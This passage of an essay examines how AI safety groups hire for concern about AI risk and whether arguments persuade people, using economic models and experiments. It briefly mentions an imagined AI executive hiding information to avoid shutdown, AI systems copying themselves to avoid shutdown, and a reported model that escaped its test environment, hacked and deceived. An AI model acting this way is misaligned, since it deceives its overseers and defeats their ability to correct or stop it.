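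In a simplified version, the worker's effort *e* is the chance of success and costs the worker *e*²/2. Success is worth 0.8 to the employer and *t* to the worker, who also gets a bonus *b* for it. The worker's expected gain is *e*(*b* + *t*) − *e*²/2, which is highest when *e* = *b* + *t*. Caring about success therefore raises effort as much as an equal bonus would, but the employer pays only for the bonus. Leaving out the fixed wage, the employer's expected gain is (0.8 − *b*)(*b* + *t*), which is highest when *b* = (0.8 − *t*)/2.

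| Worker's own stake in success (*t*) | Best bonus | Effort, or chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The worker with a stake of 0.4 gets half the bonus of the worker with no stake but succeeds 50% more often. So the charities that paid the biggest bonuses might get the least effort, because their staff would care least about the mission. Besley and Ghatak think this helps explain why for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals do.

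The result changes if workers have good offers elsewhere. If the first two workers in the table could each get 0.245 from another job, after allowing for the effort it takes, the employer would have to offer the first a bonus of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Both would succeed 70% of the time. The second worker, who is motivated, would no longer try harder than the first but would be much cheaper, so the employer would gain 0.35 from hiring the second and only 0.07 from hiring the first. This case is closer to the position of a small AI safety nonprofit that competes with AI companies for engineers.

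The model leaves out two of those employers' main problems. It assumes that all workers are equally able, so an employer never has to choose between a committed applicant and a skilled one. It also assumes that employers can see exactly what each worker cares about, so nobody can get a job by pretending to care about the mission.

Besley and Ghatak also consider an employer who can change the mission. In their example, the employer and the worker each have an ideal mission, and the employer does best by choosing a mission halfway between them, because the worker then tries harder for a smaller bonus. An AI safety organisation that sets out to learn how dangerous AI is, as METR does, may be making this kind of compromise between people worried about AI and sceptics like Ines.

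Committed staff can also make an organisation slow to change. In the simplified model, the employer's gain depends on the sum of the employer's and the worker's stakes. If a new direction raised the employer's stake from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowered the worker's from 0.4 to 0.2, the employer's gain would fall from 0.36 to about 0.30. The employer would reject the change, although it would have gained from it if its staff cared only about money. An AI safety organisation that found evidence against its main worry could have the same problem, and so could a funder who tried to push it in a new direction.

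One remedy is to have many organisations with different missions, so that people can join one whose mission they share. Besley and Ghatak argue that this would make schools more productive, because teachers would move to schools whose methods they believed in. In AI safety, the same reasoning would support having at least a few organisations whose mission is to look for flaws in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

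### Stuffing envelopes for the other side

People usually choose where they work, which makes it hard to tell whether a shared mission makes them work harder or whether hard workers choose employers whose mission they share. In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 207 Middlebury College students to work for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in the 2012 American presidential election. They asked the students about their politics and, about two weeks later, began bringing them into a laboratory to address and stuff campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio. Every student was offered $20 for 15 minutes' work, and some could also earn 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

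| Average letters finished | $20 only | $20 plus payment per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the preferred party's candidate | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| Working for the other candidate | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Students who worked for their own side finished 72% more letters. Much of the gap came from students who wouldn't do the work at all. Of the 103 students assigned to the other side, 35 finished no letters, compared with one of the 104 assigned to their own. Payment per letter raised output by 86% among students assigned to the other side and by only 13% among those assigned to their own, which fits the model's prediction that pay can substitute for caring about the mission. Carpenter and Gong (2016) drew the same broad conclusions in the published article.

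The 72% figure comes from comparing supporters with opponents, but almost no one who applies for an AI safety job opposes preventing a catastrophe. Ines disagrees about the size of a risk, which is very different from being a Democrat who has to write to voters for Romney. A comparison with people who don't care much either way is more useful. Before the experiment, the students said how they would split $100 between themselves and a campaign. Those who gave nothing finished 12.8 letters on average. Those who gave something averaged 15.8 letters when writing for their own candidate and 7.3 when writing for the other.

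By this measure, supporting the mission raised output by roughly a quarter, and opposing it lowered output by more than two fifths. These figures are less reliable than the 72%, because the students who gave nothing may have differed from the others in more than their enthusiasm for politics. Carpenter and Gong also found that, among students working for their own side, those who gave more money didn't finish more letters. If AI safety is similar, employers gain most by avoiding people hostile to the mission, and little by picking the most fervent applicant over one who cares moderately.

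Stuffing envelopes for 15 minutes is also very different from doing research for several years. Envelopes are easy to count, so an employer can pay for each one. Good research on AI risk is much harder to measure and reward with bonuses. That makes motivation more valuable there, but it also makes it harder to check whether motivated people do better.

### Smaller effects in other tests

In the first laboratory experiment in Fehrler and Kosfeld's *Pro-social missions and worker motivation* (2014), people who could choose their job's mission put in no more effort than a comparison group. Surprised by this, Fehrler and Kosfeld ran a second experiment in which people could choose between a job with their preferred mission and another job. About a third chose the mission even when it cost them money, and these people worked substantially harder.

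The two results are consistent if only some people respond to missions. If a third of workers try 15% harder and the rest don't change, the average rises by 5%, which a small experiment could easily miss. On this reading, a mission does more to attract people who already care about it than to inspire workers in general. This reading also supports employers who treat accepting a pay cut as evidence of commitment, since the people who gave up pay to work for the mission were the ones who worked harder.

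Later experiments were more favourable to missions. *Data for: The incentive effects of missions* (Gerhards, 2016) describes experiments in which both charity employees and students chose higher effort when their own mission was closer to the project's. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* reports that people worked harder when their effort earned money for a charity, even if somebody else had picked the charity. A worthwhile purpose may therefore be enough to motivate workers, even if it doesn't closely match their own priorities. In the same experiments, employers who didn't care about the mission themselves took advantage of workers who did. The simplified model also gives employers a reason to do this, because the best bonus falls as the worker's stake rises.

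The best evidence from real jobs comes from the American government, whose priorities can change abruptly when a new president takes office. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records to voter registrations and followed more than 15,000 officials who manage government contracts. They compared the contracts each official managed under a president of their own party with those they managed under other presidents, which rules out the explanation that one party had better officials.

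Cost overruns on government contracts were higher by about 1% of the agreed price when the official handling the contract and the president belonged to different parties. On a $100,000 contract, that adds roughly $1,000 to an average overrun of $18,600. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The officials' workloads and types of contract didn't change with the president, so Spenkuch and colleagues think morale is the most likely explanation. In a separate government survey, federal employees reported more effort and felt closer to their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House.

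This effect is far smaller than the one Carpenter and Gong found, perhaps because professionals with careers and rules to follow do most of their job whatever they think of the president. Many contracts also have little to do with politics. But the effect was concentrated in contracts worth $25,000 or more, where it was 1.8% of the contract's value. In cheaper contracts it was too small to distinguish from zero. Long contracts were also delayed more under officials of the other party. Bigger and longer contracts require more judgement from the official, and research requires even more from the researcher, so AI safety organisations could lose more from a poor match than the average of 1%.

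Some of the benefit of agreement may come from working with like-minded people and have little to do with the mission. Sels and Kovács (2026) used random assignment in professional golf and found that political differences impaired individual players' performance. Golfers have no shared mission to disagree about, since each is trying to win. If the same thing happens in offices, a sceptic in an AI safety organisation and their nearby colleagues might do worse work, even if they all wanted the same outcome.

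### Career appeals and caring applicants

Critics who want AI safety programmes to screen harder for concern about AI risk worry that good pay and prestige attract people who care only about their careers. Zambia's government had a similar worry in 2010, when it created a new job for health workers in remote villages. Charities had usually filled such roles with people who wanted to help their neighbours, and officials feared that the prospect of promotion would attract people with different motives.

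Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested this with two recruitment posters. In half of 48 districts, chosen at random, the poster presented the job as a way to gain skills and boost a career, and in the other half as a way to serve the community. Recruits from both groups then trained together for a year and were told the same things about promotion, so any later difference in performance should have come from who had applied and who had been chosen.

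As the officials expected, the career poster attracted applicants who were more talented on average but cared less about helping others. Among the most talented applicants, however, the two groups cared equally, and selection panels mostly hired from among the most talented. The career recruits made 29% more household visits than the other recruits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

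The selfish appeal brought in people who cared so much because able people can usually earn more elsewhere, so they apply for a village health job only if they care about it. Suppose caring is worth between 0 and 3 to each person, and people apply if this plus the job's rewards exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. If the rewards are worth 3, the ablest applicants could earn nearly 6 elsewhere, so caring must be worth close to 3 to them. Raising the rewards to 4 brings in some people who care less, but it also brings in people who could earn nearly 7, and caring must be worth close to 3 to them too. Higher rewards therefore give an employer who hires only the ablest applicants more able workers who care just as much, while an employer who picks applicants at random gets workers who care less on average.

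This is encouraging for organisations such as METR, which pays its technical staff very well. It also suggests that a programme that chooses the best engineers may recruit people who are more concerned about AI risk than its critics expect, provided those engineers gave up better options to join. A MATS fellow may not be giving up much, since a few months in Berkeley can lead to a better-paid job at an AI company. In Zambia, the career recruits were no more likely to leave than the others, but over half of those qualified for the job had been out of work or in unpaid work during the previous year. The experiment is therefore good evidence about who applies for a job but weaker evidence about where ambitious people go afterwards.

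### Employers who hire people with the same beliefs

The Zambian recruits differed in how much they wanted to help, and the students in how much they liked Obama. By contrast, people who disagree about AI risk often want the same thing but disagree about what is true. The economist Eric Van den Steen has modelled this kind of disagreement. In his models, employers prefer people who share their view of what will work.

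Suppose a research project can use either of two methods, exactly one of which works, and the director thinks there is an 80% chance that it is the first. If the director hires a researcher who agrees and lets them choose the method, the director expects an 80% chance of success. With a researcher who prefers the second method, that falls to 20%. The director will therefore hire the researcher who agrees, who will also need less supervision. That researcher will probably work harder too, because people put more effort into work they expect to succeed. This all holds even if the director is wrong about which method works.

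*Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) argues that shared beliefs lead to more delegation, more effort, faster coordination and less monitoring. This is a considerable advantage in AI safety, where experienced supervisors are scarce. But shared beliefs also reduce experimentation and information gathering.

The research director's choice shows how agreement can lead a team to gather too little information. Suppose a test would reveal which method works, but running it would be as bad as a 30-point fall in the chance of success. Everyone who gives the first method an 80% chance will think the test a waste, since it can raise their chance of success by only 20 points. A colleague who gives the first method 30% will want the test badly, because it would raise the chance of success from 30% to 100% and would probably prove the director wrong. A team that agrees with the director will skip the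 test. If the first method's real chance is 50%, that is a mistake, because the test would have raised the chance of success by 50 points. The team won't notice the mistake, because by its own estimate the test wasn't worth running.

*Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019) shows how a group that agrees can develop norms that its members enforce even against their own beliefs, so that the norms drift away from what members think. Something like this could be happening among effective altruists, who told AE Studio that they found AI risk a less promising cause than they expected other effective altruists to. The model can't show that this is happening, but it shows that an organisation could keep rewarding high risk estimates after many of its staff had privately lowered theirs.

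Van den Steen's employers think their own beliefs are correct, but in a 2007 paper on the motivation and bias of bureaucrats, the economist Canice Prendergast argued that an employer can benefit from hiring people it knows to be biased, because they will work harder. The right bias depends on the job. Patients and pupils mostly want what society wants for them, so hospitals and schools should hire people who are especially sympathetic to them. Someone under investigation by the police or the tax office wants to be left alone, whether or not that is good for everyone else, so the police and the tax office may do better with people who are a little hostile to those they investigate.

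By this reasoning, a body that checks AI companies' safety claims should probably hire people who worry about AI risk. The companies want to hear that their systems are safe, and an inspector who suspects otherwise will look harder for problems. If the inspector finds one, the company can examine the evidence and dispute it. The case for hiring worried people is weaker when the job is to estimate the chance of extinction, because their bias directly affects the estimate and nobody can check it against the outcome.

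Prendergast also warned that employers can't rely on self-selection to supply the bias they want. The keenest applicants tend to be those the employer most wants and those it least wants. Police work, for instance, may attract both people who hate crime and people who enjoy pushing others around. A job in AI policy might likewise attract people desperate to prevent a catastrophe and people desperate to stop regulation, while those with moderate views take other jobs.

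### Concern as value times probability

Besley and Ghatak's model doesn't depend on why a worker cares about the project. The reason matters for AI risk, because a worker's stake *t* in preventing a catastrophe depends partly on how likely the worker thinks one is. A simple way to write this is *t* = *v* × *p*, where *v* is how much the worker values preventing a catastrophe and *p* is the worker's risk estimate. Two workers can then have the same stake even if one values prevention more and the other thinks a catastrophe is more likely.

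| | Value (*v*) | Risk estimate (*p*) | Stake (*t*) | Best bonus | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ines | 80 | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Someone with Karl's values and Ines's estimate | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An employer who cared only about effort would have no reason to prefer Karl to Ines. But Ines has to value preventing a catastrophe 80 times as much as Karl does to be equally motivated. She might, if she counts all the generations who would never be born and he thinks mainly of people alive today. A sceptic with ordinary values, as in the last row, looks unmotivated but may care about human survival as much as Karl does.

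Hiring for motivation therefore selects partly on the risk estimate, even if the employer never asks about it. The strength of this selection depends on how much applicants' values and estimates vary. In an invented example, applicants' typical estimate is 1%, and their values are unrelated to their estimates. Values and estimates both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the estimates. The typical estimate among the most motivated tenth of applicants is then about 6% if values vary as much as estimates, and about 3% if values vary twice as much.

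The second case may be closer to the truth, because people who work on existential risk disagree so much with the public about how bad extinction would be. Even then, an employer that thought it was selecting for values would triple the typical risk estimate among its hires.

The formula is too simple for people who are close to certain of disaster. Motivation should depend on how much someone thinks the work would lower the risk, and a person who puts the risk at 95% may think research could lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Someone with the same values who puts it at 5%, but thinks research could lower it by a full point, has ten times as much reason to do the work. Employers who hire for motivation will therefore tend to favour people who think the danger is large but preventable. They may turn away, or never hear from, people who think it is tiny or unavoidable.

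An employer who wants committed staff without this side effect could ask candidates for the lowest risk at which they would still want the job. The answer depends on what candidates value, not on their current estimate of the risk. If a stake of 0.2 is enough to make the job worthwhile, Karl should answer 20% and Ines 0.25%. Coleman and colleagues asked the public a similar question about making extinction society's top priority.

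## What people who did not volunteer make of the arguments

The ideal test of whether understanding the case for AI risk makes people concerned would be to give randomly chosen people the whole case along with the best objections. Nobody seems to have done this, but several studies have done part of it.

### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were chosen at random from researchers with submissions to two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five were recommended. The invitation offered money and asked about the benefits and risks of AI but didn't mention AI safety, so few people can have agreed because they cared about extinction. Usually fewer than 5% of the conference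 researchers replied, which is a weakness of the sample. Gates thought it leaned towards friendly, sociable people who had time to talk or wanted the money.

The researchers heard two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, someone might want an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, but be unable to express that in a form a machine can follow. The second was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. The AI chief executive might notice that it can't carry out its plans if someone shuts it down, and start leaving things out of its memos to keep people's approval.

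| Argument | Gave a view | Called it valid at some point |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't do exactly what its designers intended | 95 | 55 (58%) |
| AI will resist being switched off | 91 | 55 (60%) |

These figures are high estimates of agreement, because they include people who called an argument valid at one point and invalid at another. At least 18 people did this with the first argument and at least 15 with the second. Fewer people accepted both arguments. Of the 82 researchers who answered a follow-up email months later, 30 had accepted both, so a case that needed both would have failed to convince nearly two thirds of them.

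Still, a little over half of the researchers who had never heard of AI alignment accepted the first argument, compared with a little under two thirds of those who had. This is some of the best evidence that concern follows from understanding, since many people found the argument sound without having sought it out. But nobody asked the researchers for a risk estimate, and they could accept the argument without expecting a catastrophe. Many who disagreed gave reasons like Ines's, such as that people would test AI systems and catch any problems before releasing them. About a fifth thought AI would never be able to do every human job, and they were less likely to accept the arguments. That view is probably less common now, so the same interviews might produce more agreement today.

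In reply to a follow-up email sent five or six months after the interviews, 42 of the 82 said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new at work. The email had no question about which way their beliefs had moved. People who had rejected the first argument reported a lasting effect more often (about 60%) than people who had accepted it (45%). None of the 13 researchers who showed some interest in working on alignment during the interviews later reported doing anything new.

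These interviews are close to the ideal test in one important way, because the researchers didn't choose the subject and couldn't easily leave when an argument failed to convince them. They are further from it because the researchers heard two arguments from an interviewer whose role was to present reasons for concern.

### Forecasters who argued for months

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of AI risk than AI experts did. The tournament also tested whether the two groups could persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for participants to predict accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's predictions. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people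 changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Superforecasters are a useful group because their title doesn't depend on their views about AI. But they did volunteer to spend months thinking about the end of the world, and 19% of them dropped out. The experts were much less like a random group. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out. The format may also have made persuasion difficult. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten most of their own reasoning.

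In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and more conversation, including video calls. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading and debate between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried experts. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

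| | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |

The gap between the groups shrank only from 5.8 to 5.3 units of log-odds, and many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't the reason their views changed. Lack of effort or understanding doesn't explain this well, since the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the typical worried expert spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments.

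This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that sceptics just haven't understood the arguments. But the institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the sceptics probably included many who had already heard the main arguments and rejected them. A random group would contain more people who had never thought about the question, and they should be easier to persuade. The result is also evidence against the idea that the worried experts simply hadn't heard enough good objections, since two months of objections from skilled forecasters lowered their median only to 20%.

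The two sides agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as through a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried experts gave 40%.

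The worried experts also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. Trammell's model predicts this difference, because people who distrust long arguments leave before the end of one. A reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which takes several steps, while a sceptic can point out that it has never happened before. The worried experts thought the sceptics' position relied on a long chain of steps, because in their view many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

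In the tournament, the experts came closer than the superforecasters to predicting AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts were also closer on three other tests, although both groups underestimated AI's progress.

| Result that AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
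| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average, including the Mathematical Olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' views on AI, though perhaps not much less to their views on extinction. The sceptics in the later debate already expected very powerful AI this century but doubted that it would kill everyone. They said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than theory would, such as a finding by METR or a similar group that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

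Some evidence of that general kind now exists. Engagious, a consultancy that tested messages about AI on focus groups, uses the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Nobody seems to have since asked the 11 sceptics whether this changed their estimates.

### Readings and headlines assigned at random

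Field, whose survey found that AI experts who knew safety terms were more concerned, also ran a small experiment. Each expert received one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article on preventing AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change could easily have been due to chance.

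This experiment has the right structure, but it was too small and too brief to settle much. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so it could have detected only a fairly large difference between the texts' effects. The readings took less than five minutes. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to.

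In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments. They randomly assigned participants to see headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to see no headlines. In two of the experiments, people who saw five headlines about existential risk rated AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who saw no headlines. The evidence of an effect was weaker on a ten-point scale.

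Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the headlines caused the increase. But headlines contain hardly any argument, so the experiments show that people become a little more worried when they read that others are worried. Karl became worried in much the same way. If a short course had the same effect, its organisers could mistake participants' deference for understanding.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which Americans read one short argument each and estimated the risk from AI before and after. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the 11 arguments was a dummy that consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and people rated it the third most compelling.

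In an earlier, smaller round, 40 people saw counterarguments listed below each argument. Of these, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. With so few people, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that including objections can lead newcomers to lower their estimates instead of raising them. If so, experiments without objections are a poor guide to how people would respond to the whole debate.

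The public's estimates also depend heavily on the format of the question. A reader of the tournament report pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

Volunteers change their estimates much more readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, of the 15 people at the Harvard talk who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. They heard an hour of talk, discussion and questions, which should persuade more people than a paragraph does, and the speaker, Nate Soares, helped write up the results. Someone who judged the arguments by their effect on that audience would greatly overestimate their effect on other people.

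### Does learning cause worry, or worry cause reading?

Field found a link between knowing about AI safety and worrying about AI. This link fits both views, because people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety. The survey asked each person only once, so it can't show which came first.

Suppose 200 researchers answer such a survey, and half of them have read about AI safety. Of the 100 readers, 40 are worried, compared with 20 of the 100 others. Reading could have caused this difference, if 20 people in each half were worried originally and reading made another 20 worried. But the figures would be the same if 60 people were worried from the start and reading changed nobody's mind, as long as 40 of those 60 chose to read, along with 60 of the 140 who weren't worried.

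The other evidence doesn't point clearly either way. Familiarity made only a modest difference to whether the researchers interviewed in 2022 accepted the arguments. Before the Harvard talk, people who knew the subject well gave no higher estimates than newcomers did, though a link would be hard to detect in an audience where nearly everyone was interested in AI risk. The randomly assigned readings should have shown which way the causation runs, but they were too short. Both explanations could also be true of the same person, who worries a little, reads a book because of it and then worries more.

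### Whether wider concern weakens the filter

Worrying about AI risk is no longer unusual. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes extinction as a question that has moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate. If most people are concerned, a programme that selects for concern should turn fewer people away.

Few surveys have repeated the same question, so it is hard to tell how much concern has risen. The November study still compares its language models with the AI researchers Grace and her colleagues surveyed in 2023. Public concern was already widespread that year. In a July 2023 poll of American voters cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only about 40%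 of Harvard undergraduates, who are more similar to the people AI safety programmes recruit, agreed in 2024.

Most concern about AI is about things other than existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked researchers to name their single biggest worry. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% the problem of aligning or controlling AI, while 11% named malicious use. The answers date from the summer of 2024, and only 7.6% of those invited took part. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misuse. But a programme that selected people whose main worry is extinction would have ruled out nearly all of these researchers.

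A newer study of 272 AI experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found little agreement on which dangers matter most. Each expert picked the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%, and dangerous capabilities got 22%. Some experts may have left out dangers they expect after 2030.

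People who campaign on AI risk have noticed the same thing among the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Engagious likewise recommends starting with jobs, privacy and harm to children, and leaving catastrophe until last. Someone who became worried about AI this way might sincerely tell an application reviewer that they care about AI going well, while having no view on extinction.

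Even if risk estimates have risen, the effect depends on how a programme selects applicants. In a hypothetical example, the log-odds of applicants' risk estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. One programme admits everyone who puts the risk at 20% or more, and another admits the top tenth of applicants by estimate.

| Typical applicant | Share who reach 20% | Typical estimate of those who reach 20% | Typical estimate of the top tenth |
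|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 35% | 42% |
| 15% | 41% | 42% | 71% |

When the typical applicant's estimate rises from 5% to 15%, the programme with a fixed cut-off turns away 59% of applicants instead of 85%, and the people it admits differ less from the other applicants. The programme that ranks applicants still turns away 90%, and its typical recruit's estimate is now 71%. Wider concern would therefore help someone like Ines only at programmes that admit anyone who is concerned enough. MATS turns away nearly all its applicants, so if its reviewers reward extra concern at all, a more worried pool of applicants could lead to a more worried cohort.
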